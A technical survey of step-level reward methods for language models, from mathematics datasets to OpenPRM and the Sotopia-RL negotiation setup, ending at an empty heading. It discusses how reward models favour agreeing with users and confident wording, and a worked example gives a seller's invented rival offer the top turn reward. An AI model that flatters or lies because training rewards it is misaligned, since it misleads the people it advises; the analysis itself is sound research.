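# Step-level rewards for advice, disagreement and moral reasoning

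## How step-level rewards work in mathematics, and what they depend on

A step-level reward is a score for one part of a language model's work, such as a line of a calculation, a sentence of an explanation or a turn in a conversation. Developers use these scores to train models and to pick the best of several answers a model has written. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where a problem has a right answer and a competent reader can check each line. In September 2026, *PRO-Step*, a paper on models that look up documents while they reason, described the field as still concentrated on formal reasoning. Some researchers have tried to apply the method to advice, disputes and moral questions, where people disagree about the answer or success depends on how somebody else responds. In these areas, it is much less clear what a score for a single step measures.

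### Rewarding the answer and rewarding the steps

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In one common version, which Yang, Fu and colleagues describe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average score of a group of attempts at the same question.

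An outcome reward scores only the final answer. In mathematics this is easy to check, since a program can compare the model's final number with the known one. But a twelve-line solution with one slip gets the same zero as twelve lines of nonsense, and the score doesn't show which line went wrong. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called the credit assignment problem. An outcome reward also gives full marks to a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

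A process reward scores the steps themselves. Nobody can read and grade every step that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to do it. This process reward model reads the problem and the solution so far and gives the latest step a score r between 0 and 1. Its training data consists of solutions with a label y after each step, 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and training minimises the penalty

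−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

For a correct step, a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Many datasets record only where the first error occurs. Every step before the error counts as correct, and the step containing it counts as incorrect. The labels for later steps are a matter of convention, because "correct" no longer has a clear meaning there. For example, a step may correctly double a number that was already wrong.

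### The first hand-labelled data

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first careful comparison of step-level and outcome rewards. It used grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and everything after it as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

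The kind of supervision made little difference to final answers. With an outcome-trained reward model choosing among samples, a model that learned only from whether its answers were right failed on 16.6 percent of problems, and one that learned from human-written solutions failed on 14.8 percent. Supervision made a larger difference to the reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4 percent from the first model contained a bad step, compared with 4.4 percent from the second. The second model's rate fell to 3.5 percent when a process reward model chose the samples instead. For example, one problem with a right answer but a bad step concerned a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its solution included the line that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

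OpenAI then repeated the comparison at a much larger scale. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to the harder competition-style problems of the MATH dataset and released PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. It has served as a reference point ever since. The labellers chose among three labels:

- *neutral*, for a step that is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that a reader can easily verify;
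- *positive*, for a step that meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution;
- *negative*, for everything else.

In nearly all of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. Labellers received the correct final answer, partly because it could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They were not given a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one approach. Before the work began, the team admitted only people who matched the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time on 30 test questions. The team also mixed further test questions into the work and removed labellers whose quality had slipped.

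The resulting process reward model, choosing among up to 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, picked a correct one for 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on rather different data, so the gap between them may not come only from the kind of supervision. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that varied only the kind of supervision, with the large process reward model supplying the labels in place of humans. Process supervision gave better results at every data size.

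### Labels from sampled continuations

Hand labels on this scale are expensive, and most later work has tried to avoid them. The best-known way of doing so comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, who defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate that potential, they cut a solution off after the step, let a language model finish it several times, and checked each final answer against the known one. The step's score is the share of continuations that succeed:

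score = (continuations that reach the known answer) / (continuations sampled).

A cruder variant labels a step good if any continuation reaches the correct answer. Wang and colleagues used it to produce training data, with eight continuations per step, and labelled the steps of around 440,000 solutions without human annotators. Rewards from a model trained on these labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. Rewards from an outcome-trained model raised it to 81.8 percent on GSM8K and 31.3 percent on MATH.

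Suppose a solution has reached its third line. Eight continuations from that point give six correct answers. The model now writes its fourth line, and eight continuations from there give two. How good was the fourth line? The answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict on the fourth line |
|---|---|---|
| Any success | at least 1 of 8 | good |
| Share of successes | 2/8 | 0.25 |
| Change in the share | 2/8 − 6/8 | −0.50 |
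| Ratio of the shares | (2/8) ÷ (6/8) | 0.33, bad if the threshold is a third or more |

The line looks like a blunder, yet the any-success rule passes it. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the rule for giving the same label to a step that raises the chance of success from 10 to 50 percent and one that lowers it from 60 to 55. The paper instead labels each step by comparing the success rates before and after it.

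Scoring each step by the change in the chance of success also suits credit assignment, because it divides the outcome among the steps. The changes over a whole solution add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the chance of success at the start, since the intermediate values cancel.

Eight continuations is a small sample, though. If the true chance of success were one half both before and after the fourth line, the number of successes would still fall by four or more about once in 26 tries by luck alone. A training set can hold a million steps, so it could contain many such falls. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) criticises the usual training objective for treating a count such as 2 out of 8 as if the true chance were exactly 25 percent. It proposes training on the count itself, so that a small sample has less influence than a large one.

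### Three meanings of a good step

The labelling rules above differ in what they measure. A step can be good because it is *valid*, meaning that what it states is true or follows from what came before. It can also be good because it *raises the chance of success*, which is what sampled continuations estimate, or because it is *useful to a reader* who wants to follow the argument, check it or learn from it.

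A step can easily have one of these qualities without the others. A substitution can be valid without bringing the solution any closer to the answer. A lucky guess raises the chance of success without any valid reasoning. A sentence explaining why a method applies may be the most useful line for a student, even if the model would have reached the answer just as often without it.

Most labelling schemes blend the three. In PRM800K, a "positive" step must be correct, easy to check and make progress. In *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends process reward models beyond mathematics, a good step must be correct, easy to verify, appropriate to its context and insightful. A sensible attempt counts as insightful even if it leads nowhere, while a correct step that adds little, such as "Good job!", gets a middling label. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) are unusually explicit about the ambiguity.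 In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, they note that some researchers use "process reward model" to mean a predictor of eventual success, while they use it to mean a judge of correctness.

In mathematics the blending does limited harm, because invalid steps usually lower the chance of a right answer. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, yet it agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time and with final-answer labels only 77 percent of the time. It had more or less learned to check steps. The researchers warn against expecting this elsewhere, since manipulating a user, for example, may well raise the satisfaction the user reports.

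### Noise in sampled labels

Even in mathematics, validity and eventual success match less closely than the early results suggested. Wang and colleagues checked their sampled labels by hand on 160 steps from GSM8K and found 86 percent agreement. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared sampled labels with the human labels in PRM800K, whose problems are harder, using seven models to write the continuations, and found between 61.0 and 66.5 percent agreement.

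They describe two ways a label can be wrong. A wrong step gets a good label if the model later corrects the mistake, and a correct step gets a bad label if the model makes an error further on. Under the any-success rule, sampling more continuations makes the first problem worse. If the model recovers from a certain mistake one time in ten, that mistake has a 34 percent chance of being labeled good with four continuations and a 57 percent chance with eight. This probably explains why Wang and colleagues saw label accuracy fall when they used more than four continuations.

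Multimodal problems, which combine text and images, show the same pattern. According to *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), steps that earn a positive label from only a few successes affect training like bad steps mislabeled as positive.

Xie and colleagues address false successes with a judge model, a language model that evaluates another model's output. It reads each successful continuation and discounts it if it succeeded by explicitly correcting the step in question. Agreement with the human labels then rises to between 66.7 and 71.0 percent. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also combines sampling with a judge model. Human labels remain valuable for locating errors in particular. In the experiments of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically generated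 pseudo-labels did very poorly at this task.

Part of the gap between the human and sampled labels exists because the human labels measure validity and the sampled ones measure the chance of success, and sampling more continuations will not close that part. The gap also seems likely to widen as problems get harder, because a correct final answer becomes weaker evidence that the steps leading to it are valid. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test set for finding the first wrong step, includes many solutions with correct final answers. Annotators found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of these for grade-school problems and in 51.8 percent for the hardest olympiad-level ones.

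### Measuring agreement between labellers

Human labels have their own noise, and raw percentages describe it badly. If two people each call 90 percent of steps good, they will agree on most steps even if neither has read them. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. Cohen's kappa, for two labellers, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share to expect by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level and negative for anything worse.

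Suppose two labellers rate the same 100 steps. Both call 85 of them good and both call 5 bad. They disagree on the other 10, and each labeller calls five of those good. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each labeller said "good" 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If they had instead agreed on 45 good steps and 45 bad ones, and split the other 10 the same way, observed agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

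Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for any number of labellers. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the steps at random. It works even when some labels are missing, and on an ordered scale it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. For the first example above, alpha is 0.45.

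Uesato and colleagues report that raters agreed 92 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.915, when finding the first wrong step in the training solutions. Agreement was 87 percent, but kappa only 0.34, when they judged whether a solution with the right final answer was sound throughout. Part of the drop in kappa arises because it corrects for chance agreement, which was high because most of those solutions were sound. The team attributes the rest to mistakes being subtler in solutions with right answers. The disagreement also affects the results, since the 12.4 percent rate of flawed reasoning quoted earlier becomes 2.1 percent if both raters must see an error and 22.8 percent if one is enough.

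Annotators often disagree on harder material too. On one portion of *ProcessBench*, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8 percent of solutions. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, discarded about 15 percent of its data during annotation, including solutions on which three annotators could not reach a majority.

### What mathematics supplies and other tasks may not

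Step-level rewards in mathematics depend on three conditions. First, the problem has a known answer. Methods that score a step by sampling continuations from it need that answer to check the results, and the human labellers could see it too. Second, a reader can check a step using only that step and the ones before it. Third, labellers mostly agree, so a label that differs from the others is probably a mistake.

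Ground truth is the standard used to judge whether a label is correct. It is *contested* when informed people disagree about that standard, and *social* when other people's responses set it. Contested and social ground truth cause problems for different parts of the method.

In one moral dilemma, a dying patient has made a nurse promise to keep his diagnosis from his daughter, who may have inherited the disease. A model's reasoning includes the step "her health outweighs the promise". There is no known answer to test continuations against, and two careful labellers can disagree about the step without either being mistaken. Local checking is still partly possible, because whether the disease is hereditary is a matter of fact, and a reader can see whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But the quality control that worked for PRM800K could have a different effect here. In mathematics,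 Uesato and colleagues looked at the annotators they had excluded for low agreement and found that most of the disagreements came from errors. In the nurse's case, a 75 percent agreement rule might exclude everyone with a particular view of promises.

A step in advice cannot be checked on its own, because its result depends on how the listener responds. Suppose someone who has missed a promotion is asked, "Have you asked your manager why?" One person finds the question helpful and another hears an accusation. A reader cannot tell from the sentence alone which will happen, and even labellers who agree unanimously may be wrong about a particular listener. Sampling continuations requires simulating the listener as well, so any errors in the simulation carry over into the scores.

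A dispute can have both problems at once. Suppose two brothers have inherited a house, and a mediator proposes an independent valuation. The proposal may or may not bring them closer to a settlement, depending on how they react to it, which is a social matter. It is also contested whether an even split would be fair, given that one brother nursed their mother for six years.

Milder versions of this problem appear even in domains that don't involve morals or feelings. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2026), point out that a step in a derivation differs in kind from a step in a program's execution, so process reward models need readapting for each domain. For AI agents that act through a series of operations, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and that developers have to estimate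 it from eventual outcomes. Developers can then judge a step only by its chance of leading to success, and if success means a satisfied user, a flattering step can score as well as an honest one.

Gadetsky and colleagues train a process reward model without human labels or known answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measure the probability a language model assigns to those signs, which gives a plausibility score for every possible position of the first error. Scoring several solutions together makes the scores more reliable. They then train the process reward model to favour the plausible positions. On the grade-school part of *ProcessBench*, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions) of 58.3, against 49.8 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time. On the hardest part, the figures were 39.8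 and 26.6. It picked the best of eight solutions as well as a counterpart trained on human labels.

The method works because the underlying language model already judges mathematical steps fairly well. Other people had labelled a test set, which let the team show that the method works. The same procedure applied to the nurse's promise would reproduce the language model's existing moral leanings, and there would be no agreed test set to show whether those leanings were any good.

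## Scoring sentences from preferences between whole answers: OpenPRM

The easiest way to extend step-level rewards beyond mathematics is to use other subjects that have an answer key. *VersaPRM* uses MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and philosophy. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each of 5,750 questions, and a larger one looked for the first bad step in each solution. The researchers then used these labels to further train a process reward model that had already been trained on PRM800K.

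To test VersaPRM, they sampled 16 solutions to each new question. Majority voting picks the most common answer among the 16. In the weighted version, each solution's vote counts for as much as its lowest step score, so a single bad step weakens it. Plain voting got 35.93 percent of the law questions right, and weighting the votes with VersaPRM raised this to 43.86 percent, a gain of 7.9 points. The best model trained only on mathematics gained 1.3 points. (The paper's abstract attributes this gain to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but the results table lists it under Math-Shepherd and shows a gain of 0.35 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.) VersaPRM's gains were smaller in philosophy, at 4.3 points, and in history, at 1.5.

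None of this works for open-ended tasks, because the method relies on the answer key throughout. The labelling model could see the correct option. When the researchers took away both the key and the written definitions of good and bad steps, the model's agreement with their own checks fell from 83 percent to 7 percent on solutions it had originally passed. They had checked only 30 of those solutions, and they removed both aids at once, so the effect of the key alone is unclear. Voting also needs answers that can match, and sixteen replies to someone who has missed a promotion will all be different. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) derives process rewards from critiques written by people, and its authors note a similar limit, that the method may not transfer to fully open-ended tasks without any ground truth.

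### From whole answers to sentences

*OpenPRM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer key with existing reward models for open-ended tasks. Such a model learns from pairs of complete answers in which a human or AI rater preferred one to the other, and it gives any new answer a single score. OpenPRM spreads that score over the answer's sentences as follows.

1. Language models write 64 answers to each prompt. Most of the prompts are general instructions, and the rest are science and mathematics questions.
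2. Each complete answer receives a reward. For open-ended prompts this comes from one or more existing reward models, whose scores are averaged.
3. A program splits each answer into sentences. In practice it cuts wherever a full stop precedes a line break, so a "sentence" can be a short paragraph.
4. The program merges similar sentences that occupy the same position and follow the same earlier text. It measures similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. The result is a tree, with the prompt at the root and a complete answer at the end of every branch.
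5. Each sentence gets the mean reward of the answers that pass through it.

In symbols, if L(P) is the set of complete answers that pass through sentence P, and R_k is the reward of answer k, then

V(P) = (sum of R_k over all k in L(P)) / |L(P)|.

Suppose four replies to the person who missed a promotion score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two open with "Your manager clearly overlooked you", and the last two with "It's hard to say why they chose someone else". The first opening scores (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8 and the second (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. If the replies have no later sentences in common, each later sentence gets the score of the one reply it appears in, so a clumsy third sentence in the best reply gets 0.9.

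OpenPRM turns the tree into training pairs. Each pair consists of two continuations of the same text whose values differ by more than a threshold, which is 0.2 for science and mathematics and 1.0 for general instructions, where the reward models use a wider scale. With a threshold of 0.2, the two openings above would form a pair. The new model r then learns to score the better partial answer p_c above the worse one p_r, given the prompt x, by minimising

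−log σ(r(x, p_c) − r(x, p_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is 0.69 if the model scores both openings equally, 0.13 if it scores the better one 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the worse one 2 points higher. All pairs whose gap in the tree passes the threshold have the same weight, so 0.8 against 0.3 counts as much as 0.8 against 0.5. The same formula applies to pairs of complete answers, which are treated as the longest possible partial answers.

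Merging sentences takes less computation than Math-Shepherd's method, which samples new continuations from every sentence. But it can wrongly merge sentences that give opposite advice, such as "You should tell her" and "You should not tell her", because they differ by only four characters. It may also fail to merge sentences that give the same advice in different words. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing meanings instead, though this makes building the tree slower.

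### Results on benchmarks

RewardBench, the main test, consists of pairs of answers, and a reward model's score is the share of pairs in which it ranks the better answer higher. The researchers built OpenPRM on top of two existing reward models. It raised one of them, FsfairX, from 84.4 to 89.4 percent, and the other, InternRM, from 87.6 to 91.1. Some of that improvement would have come from any further training, so the useful comparison is with the same model trained further on whole answers only:

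| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternRM, unchanged | 87.6 | 99.2 | 69.5 | 87.2 | 94.5 | 61.0 |
| InternRM, further whole-answer training | 89.6 | 87.7 | 84.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 63.4 |
| OpenPRM built on InternRM | 91.1 | 98.0 | 81.6 | 89.5 | 95.1 | 68.1 |

In this comparison, the sentence-level pairs add 1.5 points. In a separate experiment in the paper, the whole-answer version scored 88.4, which would make the difference 2.7. For FsfairX, the difference is 1.7. The 1.5 points come mostly from the easy Chat category. The whole-answer version did better on Chat Hard and Safety, where one might hope that closer attention to individual sentences would help.

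RewardBench also has known weaknesses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when developers used them for training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is considerably harder, though scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.97 across 17 reward models. More fundamentally, RewardBench tests the scoring of complete answers. The OpenPRM paper's only direct test of individual steps uses PRM800K, which consists of mathematics problems, and OpenPRM had also trained on mathematics problems. Nobody checked OpenPRM's sentence scores against human judgements of sentences in open-ended text.

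Using the scores to guide a model as it writes tests them indirectly. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer the roughly 800 open-ended prompts of AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers and the scoring corrects for length. The model's win rate was 34.6 percent with a single answer and 35.8 percent when OpenPRM chose the best of 16 complete answers. When OpenPRM instead compared partial answers after every sentence and kept the most promising, using about the same amount of computation, the win rate rose to 39.9 percent. The sentence scores evidently carry some information that also affects the AI judge's choices. On IFEval, which tests explicit instructions such as a minimum word count, the same procedure scored 75.6 percent, slightly below the 76.5 percent for a single answer.

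The researchers drew up to 128 answers per question and compared OpenPRM's choices with *coverage*, the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is correct. Coverage came close to 100 percent on most tasks. OpenPRM made better use of the extra samples than the older reward models did, but its accuracy stayed far below coverage. Finding a good answer among many remains much harder than producing one, even though lucky guesses inflate coverage somewhat. On a question with ten options, 128 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

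### Reward models on partial answers

If reward models trained on whole answers could already score partial ones, the tree would be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues tested this by showing three such models only the first few sentences of each RewardBench answer. In the Chat category, accuracy rose as the models saw more text. In Chat Hard and Reasoning, it rose and then fell, so the models ranked some pairs correctly from the opening sentences but wrongly from the complete answers. The researchers attribute the fall to errors that accumulate over a long answer and also mention a bias towards length, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

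Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in *From Outcomes to Processes*, using conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between replies. They cut both replies in each pair to the same length and measured how often a reward model favoured the one whose full version people had preferred. It did so 57 percent of the time after 5 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 60 percent after 50 tokens, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

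The better reply may not have the better opening, so this result may not be a failure of the reward models. The team also asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, as stand-ins for human readers, which of the two openings was better. Their choices matched the preference between whole replies less than 45 percent of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65 percent at 50. This casts doubt on OpenPRM's assumption that the quality of a whole answer carries over to its parts. OpenPRM relies less on that assumption when it averages over many answers with the same opening, but relies on it fully for a sentence that occurs in only one answer.

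*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) offers some opposing evidence. On 50 prompts, with one reward model, the scores of partial answers tracked the final score more closely as the answers got longer. Some of this increase is inevitable, because a longer excerpt contains more of the full answer.

### What a sentence's score means

If merging were exact and the rewards reliable, V(P) would estimate how highly the reward model will rate the finished answer if the language model continues from P. This is like the chance of success in mathematics, but with a rater's approval in place of a correct answer. A sentence therefore counts as progress if it tends to appear in answers that raters like, even if it is false or doesn't help the reader.

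An example in the OpenPRM paper shows how easily an error in an answer's score passes down to its sentences. The question asks which fallacy a debater commits by pointing out that his opponent is sweating and inexperienced. Three sampled answers all choose the correct option, *ad hominem*, but one has a reward of 0 and the others have 1, and the paper doesn't explain why. The answer with the 0 shares its opening line, a harmless promise to analyse the situation step by step, with one of the others, so that line is worth 0.5. The third answer opens with a similar promise and some analysis, and its opening is worth 1. The difference of 0.5 exceeds the 0.2 threshold, so the two openings would qualify as a training pair, and the preference between them would come entirely from a scoring mistake.

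Random mistakes of this kind average out as more answers share a sentence, but shared biases do not. We can write each reward as R = q + b + e, where q is the answer's quality, b the rater's bias and e random error. The mean of e approaches zero as the number of answers grows. If every answer that shares the sentence has the feature that the rater dislikes, the mean of b does not shrink.

Hedging is a good candidate for such a feature. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including some of the highest-ranked, on questions with known answers. Putting an expression of uncertainty in front of the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. All five were also biased towards agreeing with the user, favouring a user's wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 percent of the time on questions they could otherwise get right.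 The paper did not test InternRM or FsfairX, and the size of these biases in advice is unknown.

In the promotion example, the second opening is the hedged one. If the reward model had taken 0.6 off each hedged reply, those replies would have scored 1.0 and 0.8 without the deduction, and their opening would have scored 0.9. The confident opening scored 0.8, and a gap of 0.1 is too small to form a training pair. The pair would therefore exist only because of the bias, and OpenPRM would learn from it to favor openings that blame the manager, even with no information about the manager.

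Zhang and colleagues report that OpenPRM reduces length bias. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.37 for InternRM and 0.05 for OpenPRM. They credit the sentence-level training, but they don't give the correlation for the version trained only on whole answers, which would be needed to confirm this. On a separate test of six known biases, accuracy on the length items rose from 58.8 to 88.2 percent. It fell from 100 to 83.3 percent on items that test whether a reward model favours text that continues the prompt over text that follows the instruction.

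A low correlation with length is weak evidence in any case. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, penalised length and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a longer correct one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions. Of the 30 published attempts to remove biases that they examined, none reported enough evidence to rule out that one bias had replaced another. Ruling this out for OpenPRM would require training a model on its scores and measuring several biases in that model.

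### Judging steps against written principles

The alternative is to state in advance what a good step should do. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with models that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. A step is one turn, made up of reasoning, a search query and the retrieved text. There is no reference answer for what to search next, so a judge model scores each turn against written principles, mainly whether the model extracts the right information, writes a suitable query and is right to search at all. The judge adds up the points and divides by the maximum, so a turn with 4 points out of 6 scores 0.67.

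The final answer does have a reference, and a program checks it for an exact match. The training reward for a step combines the two:

step reward = process score + outcome − 1,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The turn that scored 0.67 earns 0.67 if the final answer is right and −0.33 if it is wrong. Even a perfect turn earns nothing in a failed attempt, which stops the model from collecting rewards for tidy searches that lead nowhere. It also means that good work goes unrewarded whenever a later turn spoils it.

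Across seven question sets, the best model with 3 billion parameters answered 37.5 percent of questions correctly, compared with 32.7 percent for the best method that rewarded only final answers, a relative gain of 15 percent. For models with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 40.0 and 38.1 percent, a relative gain of 5 percent. On three of the question sets, removing the principles cut accuracy from 49.1 to 35.5 percent, and using the two rewards without the combining formula cut it to 38.4 percent.

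Xu and colleagues also tried using Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference-trained reward model, to score steps. With its scores, the 3-billion-parameter model reached only 29.2 percent, less than with no step rewards. This suggests that reward models trained on general preferences are poor judges of individual steps, though it doesn't test OpenPRM, because Skywork had no special training on partial answers.

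The principled judge is unreliable. It was right 61.3 percent of the time on a benchmark with nearly equal numbers of good and bad steps, compared with 59.0 percent for the same model before training. The benchmark's labels began as scores from two AI models applying the principles, and the researchers dropped about 15 percent of the data because the two scores differed by more than 0.4. In one example that the researchers present as a success, the judge rightly marks down a model for searching for the literal word "query", but accepts the model's false claim that the singer King Diamond, who is Danish, was born in Germany.

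Written principles have an advantage for advice and moral questions because people can read a principle such as "acknowledge the person's disappointment before suggesting anything" and object to it, which they can't do with a preference buried in a reward model. The method's formula is harder to carry over, because it relies on a final answer that a program can check, and a reply about a missed promotion has none. If a reward model trained on whole-answer preferences supplied the outcome score instead, its bias toward confidence and agreement would again affect every step's reward.

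## Scoring each turn in a negotiation: Sotopia-RL

A negotiation comes closer to having a final answer than advice does, because each side wants something and either gets it or doesn't. Developers can reward that outcome, but they still have to work out which turns produced it. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to do this, then uses its judgments to train a small language model to negotiate, persuade and cooperate.

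### The Sotopia environment

Training and testing both take place in Sotopia, a collection of role-plays that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created in *SOTOPIA* to test the social skills of language models. In one scenario, somebody is selling an antique chair for $100. The seller's goal is to get $90 and the buyer's is to pay $80, but neither knows the other's goal. The players take on characters with jobs, personalities and secrets. Friends can see each other's profiles except for the secrets, while strangers can't see each other's profiles at all. On each turn a player can speak, make a gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave. The conversation ends when somebody leaves or after 20 turns.

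A judge model then reads the whole conversation and scores each player on seven dimensions. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and compared its scores with the average scores of several human raters. The last column gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human averages when models played the characters.

| Dimension | Range | What it covers | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
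| Goal | 0 to 10 | how far the player achieved the private goal | 0.71 |
| Financial benefits | −5 to 5 | money and longer-term economic gains | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | whether ties and reputation improved or suffered | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | whether the player acted naturally and in character | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | new and important information the player gained | 0.33 |
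| Social rules | −10 to 0 | breaches of norms or laws | 0.33 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | secrets the player gave away | 0.22 |

The human raters agreed only moderately with each other (agreement coefficient 0.50). GPT-4 often gave higher scores than they did for social rules and secrets. Later papers usually report the average goal score on the full set of 90 scenarios and on a hard set of 14.

### Two differences from mathematics

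Yu and colleagues give two reasons why social tasks need their own kind of reward. First, the quality of a turn is only loosely connected to success. A correct answer in mathematics usually requires correct steps, but in a negotiation a misleading claim may help secure a better deal. Second, success has several dimensions. A friendly remark may not improve the price but still keep the other side talking long enough to agree.

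### From one final score to a reward for each turn

The training data consists of conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides. For each dimension, GPT-4o then reads a finished conversation and rates how much each of one player's turns mattered, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a significant one. These ratings become credits between 0 and 1. The reward for turn t is

r_t = G × A_t,

where G is the final score on that dimension and A_t is the turn's credit. The credits need not add up to 1, so two turns can both receive full credit.

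Because the dimensions have different ranges, the next step puts each of them on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average:

normalised reward = (r_t,d − min_d) / (max_d − min_d)

final reward = (1/N) × (sum of γ_d × normalised reward over all N dimensions d).

Here γ_d is the weight of dimension d. The final version of Sotopia-RL uses only goal, relationship and knowledge, with equal weights.

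The formula doesn't specify which set of rewards the minimum and maximum come from. If they came from a single conversation, the final score would cancel out, and a failed negotiation would yield the same rewards as a successful one. Yu and colleagues intend turns in failed conversations to get lower rewards, so the minimum and maximum presumably come from the whole training set.

Suppose the chair seller ends with a goal score of 9, a relationship score of 3 and a knowledge score of 3, after these three turns:

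1. "Good morning! Are you furnishing a new place?"
2. "Someone else has offered me $95 for it." (Nobody has.)
3. "Make it $96 and I'll carry it to your car."

If the training data covers the full range of each scale, the rewards might be:

| Turn | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 × 9 = 0 | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | (0 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 0 × 3 = 0 | (0.9 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.47 |
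| 3 | 2/3 × 9 = 6 | 2/3 × 3 = 2 | 0 × 3 = 0 | (0.6 + 0.7 + 0)/3 = 0.43 |

The goal reward can never fall below zero. A turn that almost wrecked the deal therefore gets the same 0 as a harmless greeting.

The judge needs the whole conversation to assign credit, but during training the model needs a score as soon as it has written a turn. Yu and colleagues therefore train a second model, the reward model R, to predict the final reward from the conversation so far (s_t) and the new turn (a_t). It minimises the average of

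(R(s_t, a_t) − r_t)².

The best prediction under this rule is the average reward that similar turns received in similar situations. The reward model therefore estimates the value of a turn roughly as sampled continuations estimate the value of a step in mathematics, but it uses a judge's credit instead of a count of correct answers.

The language model, Qwen2.5-7B, first learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. Then, at many points in simulated conversations, it writes 16 alternatives for the next turn. The reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This saves a great deal of computation because the conversation doesn't have to be simulated to the end for each alternative.

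### Goal scores and ablations

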